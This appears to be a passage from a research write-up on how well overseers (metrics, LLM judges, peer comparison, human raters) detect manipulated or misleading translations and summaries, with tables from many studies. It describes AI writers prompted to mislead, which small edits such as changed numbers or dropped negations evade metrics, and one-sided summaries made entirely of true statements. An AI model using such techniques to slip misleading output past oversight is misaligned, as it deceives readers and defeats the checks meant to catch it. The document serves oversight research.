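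The AUC and Cohen's d can also disagree when score differences vary across sentences. The AUC ranks pairs within each sentence and then averages over sentences, so it doesn't depend on how large the differences are. Cohen's d divides the average difference by its standard deviation across sentences. If good-faith translations score higher than degraded ones by 1, 2, 5 and 12 points on four sentences, the average difference is 5 and d is 1.0. If they score higher by 4, 5, 5 and 6 points, the average is still 5 but d is 6.1. The good-faith translations score higher in every comparison in both cases, so the AUC is 1 in both. A dataset that mixes short and long sentences could easily produce the first pattern.

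#### Debatable labels

The labels add further uncertainty. One of the six "faithful" translators is told to add numerical or statistical information where possible, which invites fabrication. Another is told to compare the meaning with similar English concepts, and a third to adapt the text to American culture. Of the 15 possible pairs of faithful translators, 12 include at least one of these three. The AUC for translation therefore measures agreement among writers who were often told to depart from the source.

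The "low-effort" group includes a translator who uses only words a child could understand, which takes some skill and can preserve the meaning. It also includes one who exaggerates wildly, although a sensationalist summarizer is classed as good faith. Academic writing is classed as faithful in translation but as a style in summarization. Of the four manipulative translators, two add false sentiment, one contradicts the source, and one is told to mislead however it likes. None is specifically told to make a small factual change, such as altering a number. That kind of manipulation would be hardest to notice, and the translation scores provide little evidence about whether it can be detected.

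### Are good and bad translations too similar?

What Robertson and Koyejo call "near-identical outputs" are probably not the main problem with translations, because they should make every overseer do badly. The log-probability score and the judge with the source both separate good-faith from degraded translations about as well as they do for most summaries. Simple overlap with a human reference gives a d of 0.93 on WMT14 and 1.22 on Opus Books, the two highest values for that method in the experiment. The comparison is loose, since the overlap metric for translations differs from the one for summaries, but values this high are hard to explain if the outputs are near-identical. The prompts also make near-identical outputs unlikely, since a sarcastic translation should not look like a plain one.

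The same-source test was also weak on translation in a small rerun with Llama 3.3-70B as critic and judge. It reached a d of 1.85 on 30 sentences from Opus Books, compared with 6.71 on 100 PubMed articles. On the same 30 sentences, comparing the embeddings of outputs gave 2.23 and the judge with the source reached 4.74, so the translations still differed enough for a judge with the source to separate good ones from degraded ones. The judge without the source had earlier favored degraded literary translations (−0.62), but with Llama it slightly favored good ones (0.41, with a margin of error of 0.40).

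Saturation, as in the fact-selection model, better explains the same-source test. A translation that contradicts its source still has the same people, places and subject as an honest one, so a critic asked whether the two share a source should say yes. Asking whether the two translations contradict each other could avoid the problem.

Some evidence suggests that degraded outputs are easier to detect when a task allows more acceptable outputs. Literary prose presumably allows more acceptable translations than news, and the log-probability score, GPPM and the judge with the source all have a higher d on Opus Books than on WMT14, though the difference for GPPM is negligible. The same-source test does slightly worse on Opus Books. These results are inconclusive because they come from only two datasets, which also differ in genre.

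### Checking translations against their sources

An overseer who reads both languages, or has a model that does, can check a translation without any peers. Researchers call this quality estimation when there is no reference translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests quality estimation systems against human ratings every year. For example, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" might be translated into English as "I don't speak Spanish!" A good system should give this translation a low score and mark "I" and "Spanish" as errors.

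*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluation systems on 16 language pairs. Strong language models were best at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall, but on individual segments they did worse than three older baselines that measure similarity to a human reference. The organizers found this surprising and called for more analysis.

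People rated only the half of the inputs on which translation systems differed most, because the organizers did not want to pay for ratings of nearly identical translations. The organizers had also chosen source texts that were hard to translate. The results therefore describe the less deterministic part of translation, and an overseer of routine translations might do better or worse.

The difference between rating systems and rating segments matters more for oversight. A company choosing a translation provider can average ratings over thousands of segments, so that errors in individual ratings largely cancel, but a reader with one contract to translate can't do this. Lavie's team found that evaluation systems still had trouble locating errors and judging their severity, and performed significantly worse than humans.

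#### Hallucinated translations and small changes

A hallucinated translation is fluent text with little connection to its source. In theory, this should be one of the easiest faults for an overseer with the source to detect, since an unrelated output shares almost no information with it. But WMT25's challenge sets, collections of examples built to expose weaknesses, showed that evaluation systems could still fail to detect fluent, irrelevant content. These systems had the source, so the failure lies in how they used it. The challenge sets also exposed gender bias and poor agreement with human ratings for languages with little training data.

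How an evaluator combines its ratings can make this worse. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to rate adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency separately, then averages the two. A perfectly fluent translation that preserves none of the meaning would still get half marks. To justify its choice of judge, the paper cites WMT25 for the view that strong language models excel at evaluation and older trained metrics no longer agree well with people. That view is fair for ratings of whole systems, but not for ratings of single segments.

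Small changes cause trouble for a different reason, which is that they can alter the meaning while barely lowering the score. chrF, one of the three baselines that did well on segments, counts the sequences of one to six characters that a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the bridge", changing the 7 to a 9 still leaves a score of about 89 out of 100. A correct paraphrase, such as "The council decided by 7 votes to 4 to shut the bridge", scores far lower. Dropping a "not" also reduces the overlap only slightly. A metric can thus agree well with human ratings on average and still give a high score to a translation with the kind of error a manipulator would choose.

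An overseer who has the source can check directly whether the numbers and negations in a translation match. Omissions are also easy to judge, because a source has few acceptable translations and a missing detail is nearly always an error.

#### The 2026 evaluation

In 2026, WMT added a task closer to the decision an overseer makes, in which systems must sort segments into those with errors and those without. WMT (2026) also provides instructions with each sample and counts failure to follow them as an error. The human raters compare several translations of the same source, so they have both peer comparison and access to the source.

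*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a system for this task that asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score without requiring it to name errors. The paper shows that two evaluators with similar AUC can differ greatly in how well they sort segments when the cut-off moves. AUC measures only how well an evaluator ranks segments, but an overseer has to accept or reject each translation, usually without knowing the best cut-off. Garland and Berger therefore preferred a system that worked about equally well over a range of cut-offs.

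Their test data also show that the right answer can be unclear in translation. Where two sets of human ratings existed, they treated a segment as error-free if its average score was at least 85 out of 100 and at least one of the two sets had no marked errors. They had no ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 segments and damaged half of them with omissions, random words and pieces of source text. They concede that this is a poor substitute for real errors. A system that detects random insertions may well miss a plausible but false translation.

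Such checks no longer require the largest models. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did. WMT's 2026 findings paper, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

### Reasoning about translations and summaries

If translation errors are easier to define, a model that reasons before it answers might be especially good at finding them. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using translations from WMT23 and summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The table shows how well each model's ratings correlated with human ratings. Consistency is the part of the summary rating that covers factual agreement with the article.

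| Model | Reasoning | English–German translation | Summaries, average | Summaries, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 0.577 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.410 | 0.346 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 0.490 | 0.399 | 0.331 |
| R1 Llama 70B | Yes | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.590 | 0.375 | 0.293 |
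| R1 Qwen 32B | Yes | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 0.521 | 0.393 | 0.449 |

Reasoning did not reliably help. Three of the four reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on this translation task, and results for consistency were split. The exception in translation was o3-mini, whose correlation also rose with reasoning effort, from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high effort, while its average for summaries stayed at about 0.34. These models are now old, and Garland and Berger tested whether reasoning helped newer ones. They chose GPT-5.4 without reasoning because they had decided to use the cheapest of the options that performed similarly.

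The translation figures can't be compared directly with the lower summary figures, because they are Pearson correlations and the summary figures are Kendall correlations, which tend to be smaller. For normally distributed scores, a Kendall correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.59. On that rough conversion, the best evaluator of summaries (0.399) did as well as the best evaluator of translations (0.590). The match is only approximate because ratings on a five-point scale are not normally distributed, but these results provide no evidence that translations are easier to evaluate than summaries when the source is available.

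Averaging again made a large difference. The smallest reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, had a correlation of only 0.310 on individual English–German translations. It still identified the better of two translation systems 91.5% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek R1 did (90.8%).

### One calculation and fifty agents

A task with few acceptable outputs can also compress its input very heavily. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, Robertson (2026) gave 50 AI agents the same one-page task, which was to download the review records of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, measure the time from each paper's third review to the decision, and report summary statistics. Half the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and half on Claude Opus 4.6. They shared no files and received no starter code.

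Of the 50 agents, 36 finished. The other 14 ran out of turns while trying to get the data. Of the 36, 31 reported the same results to the decimal, with a median of 45.3 days and 82.5% of papers over the journal's five-week limit. The remaining five counted from the first review and got a median of about 69 days.

Anyone who looked at the 36 reports would notice the five that deviated. Once the starting date and the data are fixed, only one median is correct, so an honest agent has no reason to report another number. A median reduces a journal's whole review history to a single figure, which is surely much heavier compression than the 20:1 of a peer review, though Robertson places the task somewhere in the middle of the range from translation to peer review. The deviations were easy to spot because the task left almost no choice of answer, even though it discarded so much information.

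The information score Robertson used gave a much weaker result than the raw agreement. A separate agent read the reports, wrote 15 yes-or-no questions about them, and answered every question for every report. The score measures how far the answers to two questions depend on each other across the reports. It averaged 0.140, against 0.130 when Robertson shuffled the answers among the agents. The difference was statistically significant but small.

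This kind of score is low when outputs are nearly uniform. If all 36 reports give the same answer to a question, that answer can't help predict anything, and the score is zero. Two questions that both perfectly separate the five deviating reports from the other 31 get 2 × (31/36) × (5/36) = 0.24. With a single deviating report, the score would be 0.05, although one median of 69 days among 35 medians of 45.3 days would be even more striking to a reader. When only one result is acceptable, comparing the numbers directly is the better check.

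As with summaries that share an error, agreement doesn't show which group is right. The five agents were wrong because the task specified the third review, and someone had to read the task to know that. If the other 31 had misread it instead, the comparison would still have singled out the five.

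## Summarization: error rates and detector accuracy as more is discarded

An overseer who has the source can check a summary without comparing outputs. Even so, summarizers that discard more may write more statements that the source doesn't support, and overseers may find those statements harder to spot. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, summaries at 20:1 could contain more errors than summaries at 5:1, but the errors could be obvious enough for every overseer to catch.

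### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Much of the older evidence on error rates and detector accuracy comes from comparing two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points, and each one in XSum is a single sentence about a BBC article. The listed compression ratios are 13.8:1 for CNN/DailyMail and 18.5:1 for XSum.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected 2,250 model summaries, covering 250 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had three people judge every sentence. At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The gap is even wider per sentence, because the CNN/DailyMail summaries averaged three sentences. If errors in different sentences were independent, 43% per summary would mean about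 17% per sentence.

The models differed between the two datasets, but both groups included a pointer-generator network, an older design that can copy words from the article. It made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and more than 96% of its XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, models most often named the wrong person or thing, or used a pronoun with no clear referent, while on XSum they most often added information that the article didn't contain.

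*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported similar rates on XSum. Annotators marked unsupported words in four models' summaries of 500 articles. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked.

XSum discards more and has more errors, but compression may not be the main cause. Its listed compression ratio is only a third higher, and the datasets differ in other ways that affect errors more directly.

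#### References that go beyond the article

Each XSum reference was originally the opening sentence of its article, and a model has to produce it from the rest of the text. An opening sentence often gives a full name, a date or a place that the journalist doesn't repeat. When Maynez and colleagues had the same annotators check the references, 76.9% contained unsupported content, about the same share as the models' summaries.

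Models trained on about 200,000 such pairs learned to add details that weren't in the article. The journalists had added such details from their own knowledge, but the models had no source for them, and more than 90% of what they added was wrong. The models also misrepresented the article's content in 17% to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7.4% of the reference summaries.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, provide evidence that the reference summaries cause some of the errors. They used an error detector to identify unsupported words in XSum's training data, which let them train more factual summarizers without changing the task's compression ratio.

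#### Rewording and compression

XSum summaries are also more abstractive, meaning that their wording departs further from the source. Abstractiveness is separate from compression, though the two are easy to confuse. A writer could paraphrase the whole bridge article without shortening it, or cut it to a one-line quotation without rewording anything.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied abstractiveness directly. They took versions of BART trained on different datasets and had each version summarize its articles several times, with different penalties or rewards for copying long phrases. They scored abstractiveness from 0% for pure copying to 100% for entirely new wording. For each setting, people judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries. For XSum, the researchers restored the missing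 opening sentence before anyone judged the summaries.

| Training data | Abstractiveness | Sentences consistent with the source |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 18% (default) | 91% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 44% | 87% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 71% | 77% |
| XSum | 56% | 54% |
| XSum | 75% | 52% |
| XSum | 81% (default) | 45% |
| XSum | 88% | 41% |

More rewording led to more errors in both versions. But the versions still differed by 25 points when their abstractiveness was nearly the same (71% and 75%), so rewording explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from the training references, the articles or compression.

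In the same paper, Dreyer and colleagues separated the effect of the references from that of compression by training two versions of BART on Multi-News, whose summaries cover groups of articles. One version read the first 800 words of each group and the other only the first 500, but both learned from the same references. The 500-word version had less to compress, yet only 66.5% of its sentences were consistent with the source, compared with 73.5% for the 800-word version. It probably learned to make things up because its input was missing more of what the references mentioned. It also reworded more, but at equal abstractiveness its consistency was still 4.5 points lower.

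Rewording can also mislead anyone comparing summarizers. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested recent methods for making summaries more faithful and found that they didn't consistently beat a simple baseline with the same abstractiveness. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from copying more of the source text.

#### Newer models

Later language models make fewer errors, and their error rates don't follow the listed ratios. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the share of unfaithful summaries for two Llama models on three datasets:

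| Dataset | Listed ratio | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 4.8:1 | 83% | 30% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 13.8:1 | 64% | 17% |
| XSum | 18.5:1 | 70% | 25% |

The least compressed dataset, SAMSum, has the most errors. Its chat dialogues are short, but a summarizer has to work out who is speaking to whom and what "it" refers to. If the Llama summaries were about as long as those estimated earlier for GPT-4o-mini, the true ratios would be near 2:1 for SAMSum, 4:1 for XSum and 6:1 for CNN/DailyMail, and error rates would fall steadily as compression rose, though three datasets are too few to establish a trend. Model size matters far more, with gaps of 45 to 53 points between the two columns.

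Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automatic methods that split summaries into individual claims and check them against outside knowledge. Across five datasets, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries on average, whereas earlier studies had found the models more consistent than human references. The results differ partly because human writers more often add true background on purpose, which a check against the source article alone treats as an error. An overseer who checks only against the article will therefore penalize some honest writers, most of all in datasets like XSum.

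### The same source at different lengths

To isolate compression, the same writer has to summarize the same source at several lengths.

*LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews et al., 2024) compares summaries of different lengths for the same 252 documents, which average about 4,800 words and range from court opinions to television scripts. Professional writers and three language models summarized each document at 5%, 10% and 20% of its length, or ratios of 20:1, 10:1 and 5:1. Three people gave each summary an overall rating from 0 to 10. A trained model also scored attribution, the extent to which the source supports the summary, from 0 to 1.

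| Writer | Overall, 5:1 | Overall, 10:1 | Overall, 20:1 | Attribution, 5:1 | Attribution, 10:1 | Attribution, 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.52 | 7.50 | 7.25 | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.32 | 6.42 | 6.27 | 0.596 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.60 | 6.63 | 6.32 | 0.594 | 0.612 | 0.618 |
| Human writers | 7.78 | 7.44 | 6.61 | 0.615 | 0.661 | 0.644 |

The models' overall ratings barely changed as compression quadrupled, and their attribution scores rose by about 0.02. The human writers' ratings fell by more than a point, but their attribution scores didn't fall, so the problem was probably something other than unsupported statements, such as coverage. The attribution scores are only a rough guide, since their correlation with people's ratings of attribution was 0.62. Still, these results don't suggest that heavier compression leads to more unsupported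 statements.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon et al., 2025) found that extra length can be a greater risk to a summary's faithfulness than heavier compression. Four models summarized Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, once in 100–200 words and once at up to 30% of the article's length (about 3:1). In the long summaries, faithfulness generally fell towards the end. On 8,000-token articles, Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness score was 0.76 in the first fifth of its long summaries and 0.61 in the last fifth.

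Three models' short summaries also got worse towards the end, but less so, and the decline was about the same for 1,000-token articles as for 8,000-token ones. At 150 words per summary, those lengths give compression ratios of roughly 5:1 and 40:1, so an eightfold change in compression made little difference. Mistral 7B was an exception: its long summaries were often about as faithful at the end as elsewhere. Human-written CNN/DailyMail references dipped in the middle and recovered. Yang and colleagues suspect that most models come to rely on the text they have already written instead of the source. Consistent with this, summarizing an article in parts and merging the results cut the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0.

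The measure splits each sentence into simple facts and scores each fact by its best match with any single sentence of the source. A true statement that combines several source sentences can therefore get a low score. This bias would lower the scores of heavily compressed summaries most, so it can't explain why the long summaries scored badly.

#### Fewer claims, fewer errors

A short summary also has fewer chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims will contain an error 18% of the time, and one with four claims will contain an error 8% of the time, even if the writer is equally careful in both.

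This may fully explain a result from Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*. They had models summarize 100 Arabic articles with and without a 50-word limit. A jury of language models judged 7.20% of the unlimited summaries and 5.04% of the limited ones unfaithful. The limited run also used one fewer model, which could account for some of the drop. A 50-word summary probably contains less than 70% as many claims as an unlimited one, so the error rate per claim may have risen.

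Adjusting for length can reverse a comparison of faithfulness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose answers to questions about retrieved documents. GPT-5.1 judged faithfulness, with 50 answers in each setting. The concise answers scored higher before the analysis controlled for length, and the verbose ones scored higher after. On one set of questions, answer length and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.56. The study tested answers rather than summaries, but counting errors per text creates the same problem for both.

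These experiments show that a shorter summary of the same source is as faithful overall as a longer one, and sometimes more faithful. None of them planted known errors in summaries of different lengths to see how many an overseer would find, so evidence on whether errors are harder to detect has to come from comparisons between datasets and between sources.

### How well detectors do with the source

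Detectors of factual errors take a source and a summary and judge whether they are consistent. Some test whether sentences in the source imply the summary, some generate questions and compare the answers found in the source and in the summary, and some ask a language model for the judgment. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.

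*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human judgments on CNN/DailyMail and XSum and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The table averages its results for eight detectors, four of which are ChatGPT prompts.

| Summaries written by | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from before the Transformer architecture | 73.0% | 58.3% | 14.7 points |
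| Early Transformer models | 66.8% | 62.8% | 4.0 points |
| BART, PEGASUS and T5 | 59.8% | 60.1% | −0.3 points |

Detection is much worse on the more compressed dataset with the oldest summaries, but this difference disappears with the newest. Detectors lost 13 points on CNN/DailyMail because better models stopped making obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves, while the articles and the task stayed the same. A study of only the old summaries would have strongly supported the idea that compression hinders detection.

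A ninth detector, left out of the table because its training data included some of the older XSum summaries, had the opposite pattern, reaching 73.1% on the newest XSum summaries and only 59.4% on those from CNN/DailyMail. Its training probably explains this, because Goyal and Durrett, who developed the detector, found that the simple artificial errors commonly used for training don't resemble the errors models make on XSum.

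Abstractiveness makes it harder to use one detector on both datasets. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models that tests both kinds of summary, points out that overlap in wording is a weaker clue on XSum. Tang and colleagues found that detectors generally gave XSum summaries lower scores, even when the summaries were accurate, so a cut-off that suits CNN/DailyMail would reject too many of them. An overseer can avoid much of this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each dataset. Robertson and Koyejo's judge, which compared two summaries instead of applying a cut-off, did about equally well on both datasets when it had the source.

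#### Subtler errors from newer models

*FaithBench* (2024) tested detectors on summaries of 75 articles by ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These figures overstate the problem, because the benchmark uses articles selected for frequent disagreement among detectors.

Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported much better results on the same benchmark. Its method, FaithJudge, gives a language model examples of errors that people have already marked. GPT-4o rose from 56.3% with a simple prompt to 79.5% with FaithJudge, and the reasoning model o3-mini reached 84.0%. The summaries were as compressed as before, so the improvement came from better checking. An overseer with a new article may not have marked examples.

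#### Long documents and books

Models often compress longer sources more heavily because they tend to write summaries of a similar length regardless of the source's length. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that four models summarized a 4,000-token input in roughly 400 to 600 tokens, even when the prompt asked for more or less detail. A 500-token summary of a 96,000-token input would have a compression ratio of 192:1. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes books as far harder for both people and computers to evaluate because of the amount of text.

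*LongNovel* (2026) measured this difficulty with passages from Chinese and English fiction at four lengths. Half of the 600 test summaries contained errors. Some errors were natural mistakes by language models, and others came from models told to insert particular kinds of error, such as a wrong number or a reversed cause. The detectors could see the full passage. The ratios below assume three-quarters of a word per token, which is only a rough guide for Chinese.

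| Passage | Target length of summary | Approximate ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 900 words | 13:1 | 75.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 32,000 tokens | 1,000 words | 24:1 | 66.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 1,200 words | 40:1 | 68.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,500 words | 50:1 | 67.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Claude's balanced accuracy fell after the shortest passages, GPT-5.2's changed little until the longest, and DeepSeek's rose slightly. The margins of error are wide because there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 65% to 82%. But DeepSeek's results show that detection doesn't have to get worse when compression increases fourfold and the amount of text to read increases sixfold.

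Collapses in accuracy often had causes other than compression. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at the two longest lengths because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given, which *LongNovel* counts as a wrong answer. The weaker detectors seem to have trouble with long inputs in general. Passage length and compression rise together in this test, so it can't show how the same detectors would handle a 200-word and a 1,500-word summary of one novel.

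### The cost of checking a claim

An overseer with access to the source has fewer claims to check in a shorter summary, but each claim tends to draw on more of the source.

If the overseer reads both the source document and its summary, the summary's length has little effect on the total reading time. Costa-jussà and colleagues assume a reading speed of 125 words per minute, at which one of their documents takes about 39 minutes. A 20:1 summary adds two minutes and a 5:1 summary adds eight, so using the shorter one saves about an eighth of the total time. At the same speed, reading a 100,000-token novel would take about ten hours.

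A shorter summary takes less reading to check if the checker searches the source for sentences related to each claim instead of reading all of it. Dreyer and colleagues showed their annotators only the nine source sentences most similar to each summary sentence. The resulting error rates agreed closely with those of professionals who read complete summaries and articles. At 25 words per sentence, nine sentences come to 225 words, so checking four claims means reading 900 words and checking twenty means reading 4,500, nearly a whole document in the previous example.

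But this only works if the evidence for each claim is in a few places. "The council voted 7 to 4" can be checked against one sentence of the bridge article. Checking "The closure has divided the town" requires the vote, the shopkeeper's fears and anything else in the article about public opinion, and a search for similar wording may find none of it. *LongNovel* found this kind of failure in its detectors, which had trouble connecting a series of specific actions or lines of dialogue to a correct general statement. They also rejected accurate summaries because the wording had changed or minor details had been left out.

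A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose an overseer finds each relevant passage 90% of the time and recognizes a false claim only after finding every passage it depends on. The overseer also mistakes a small share of true claims for false ones, and rejects a summary if any claim in it looks false. Half the summaries are faithful, and each of the others contains one false claim.

| Summary | Claims | Passages per claim | Balanced accuracy, 1% of true claims rejected | Balanced accuracy, 3% of true claims rejected |
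|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 16 | 1 | 88% | 78% |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 85% | 82% |
| Short | 1 | 8 | 71% | 70% |

A careful overseer does best with the long summary, but one who raises more false alarms does best with the medium one, because a long, faithful summary gives more chances to reject it by mistake. The numbers of claims and passages are invented, so we can't infer from this peak where a real one would be. The example does show that accuracy could follow an inverted U even when the overseer has the source, and that the shape could depend on how reliably the overseer judges single claims.

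*LongNovel* reports a test in which false alarms added up. The detectors checked summaries in pieces of 75 characters, each against a matching part of the novel, and rejected a summary if any piece failed. On 64,000-token passages, DeepSeek-v3, an older model than the one in the table above, fell from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 81% to 83%. The paper attributes DeepSeek-v3's drop to the larger number of decisions, since it made more mistakes per decision.

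Checking claims one at a time also doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), summaries of company reports and earnings calls changed a model's financial decisions more than twice as often as rereading the original did.

### People looking for flaws

Human judges may also find errors harder to identify in more abstractive summaries. *FEQA* (2020) suggests this because people agreed less often about whether summaries were faithful for XSum than for CNN/DailyMail. The lower agreement could also mean that more XSum cases were debatable, for instance when a summary added a true detail that the article only implied.

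How people check summaries makes a large difference to how well they agree. Pagnoni and colleagues asked annotators to judge one sentence at a time and name the type of each error. On 20 summaries, half from each dataset, the annotators' majority view agreed with an expert's at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper cites an earlier study in which three annotators reached only 0.65. When Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators rate whole summaries in a pilot, agreement was lower.

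Comparing two summaries also helps. Two annotators checked 204 of the *LongNovel* summaries by reading the source and viewing a summary with errors beside one without. Their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902, even though the passages were long. Most overseers don't have an accurate summary for comparison, so this result is closer to a best case than to ordinary checking.

The other way to help people is to have a model point out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped with ordinary mistakes and with summaries that people had written to mislead. A critique reduces searching because the overseer can go straight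 to the disputed claim and the relevant part of the source.

The best-known follow-up, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), tested critiques of computer code instead of summaries. There too, model-written critiques helped people find more errors, but some described problems that didn't exist. Critiques written by people with a model's help contained fewer of these false problems than critiques from the model alone. Neither study was designed to measure how the benefit changes with compression. Critiques might help most with short summaries of long sources, where finding the evidence takes the most work, but an overseer would also find it hardest to tell a valid critique from a false one in those cases.

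## Omission and selection: misleading outputs in which every sentence is true

A summarizer can mislead readers by choosing which true statements to include. Suppose the three bullets on the bridge article gave the 7 to 4 vote, the detour and the shopkeeper's fears but left out the corroded piers. Readers might well think the council had closed a sound bridge for no good reason, yet an overseer who checked each bullet against the article would find no errors.

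### How many accurate summaries a source allows

If a summarizer either keeps a fact whole or drops it, the number of ways to keep k facts out of n is

n! / (k! (n − k)!).

| Facts in the source | Facts kept | Compression ratio | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2:1 | 252 |
| 10 | 1 | 10:1 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 2:1 | 126 trillion |
| 50 | 5 | 10:1 | 2.1 million |
| 50 | 1 | 50:1 | 50 |

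All of these selections are accurate. Heavier compression doesn't always allow more of them. With 50 facts, the number of possible selections is highest at 2:1 and falls as compression increases. The number also depends on the length of the source. At 10:1, there are ten ways to choose one fact from ten, and 2.1 million ways to choose five from 50.

Heavier compression does leave more room to be one-sided. Suppose 25 of the 50 facts favor the council. A summary with 45 facts has to include at least 20 that don't, but a summary with 25 or fewer can leave them all out. In general, if a share s of the facts favors one side, a summary can consist only of those facts once the compression ratio reaches 1/s. If only one fact in ten favors the council, a wholly favorable summary requires a ratio of at least 10:1.

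A one-sided summary is also weaker evidence of bad faith when it is shorter. A writer who picked facts at random from the 50 would produce a wholly favorable summary 2.5% of the time with five facts, 24% with two, and 50% with one.

Honest writers don't choose facts at random. If any good summary has to include the same three facts, a writer with room for five chooses only the other two, which cuts the 2.1 million possible selections to 1,081 and the 252 to 21. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently 13 models choose what to include in summaries of 10 to 200 words. When a model summarized the same text again, its selections agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries got longer, perhaps because the extra space goes to minor facts that a model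 includes in some runs and not others.

### Two accurate summaries of one trial

A clinical trial published in 2002 compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, reproduce its abstract with the names of the treatments removed. One could summarize the results in either of these ways:

- **Favorable:** The disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with B. Responses lasted longer with A, and patients tolerated both treatments well.
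- **Unfavorable:** Treatment A did not significantly delay progression compared with B. Tumors shrank in 17.5% of patients on either treatment, and 35.4% of patients on A died, against 33.5% on B.

The summaries are 29 and 30 words long, so their compression ratios are nearly the same. Both are accurate, but a patient could easily come away wanting treatment A after reading only the favorable one, or wanting to avoid it after reading only the unfavorable one. The favorable summary leaves out that the difference in progression, the trial's main measure, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.43). The unfavorable one includes a small difference in deaths that could also be due to chance, and leaves out that responses lasted longer with A.

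To compare ways of checking such outputs, suppose an overseer has five questions. Did treatment A significantly delay progression? Did tumors shrink in more patients? How long did responses last? How many patients died? Did patients tolerate the treatments? Suppose also that an honest peer reports no significant difference in progression, equal response rates and good tolerability.

| Check | Favorable summary | Unfavorable summary |
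|---|---|---|
| Does the source support every statement? | Yes | Yes |
| How many of the five questions does it answer? | 2 | 3 |
| Does it answer the question about the main measure? | No | Yes |
| Does it come from the same source as the peer? | Yes | Yes |
| How many of the peer's three findings does it share? | 1 | 2 |

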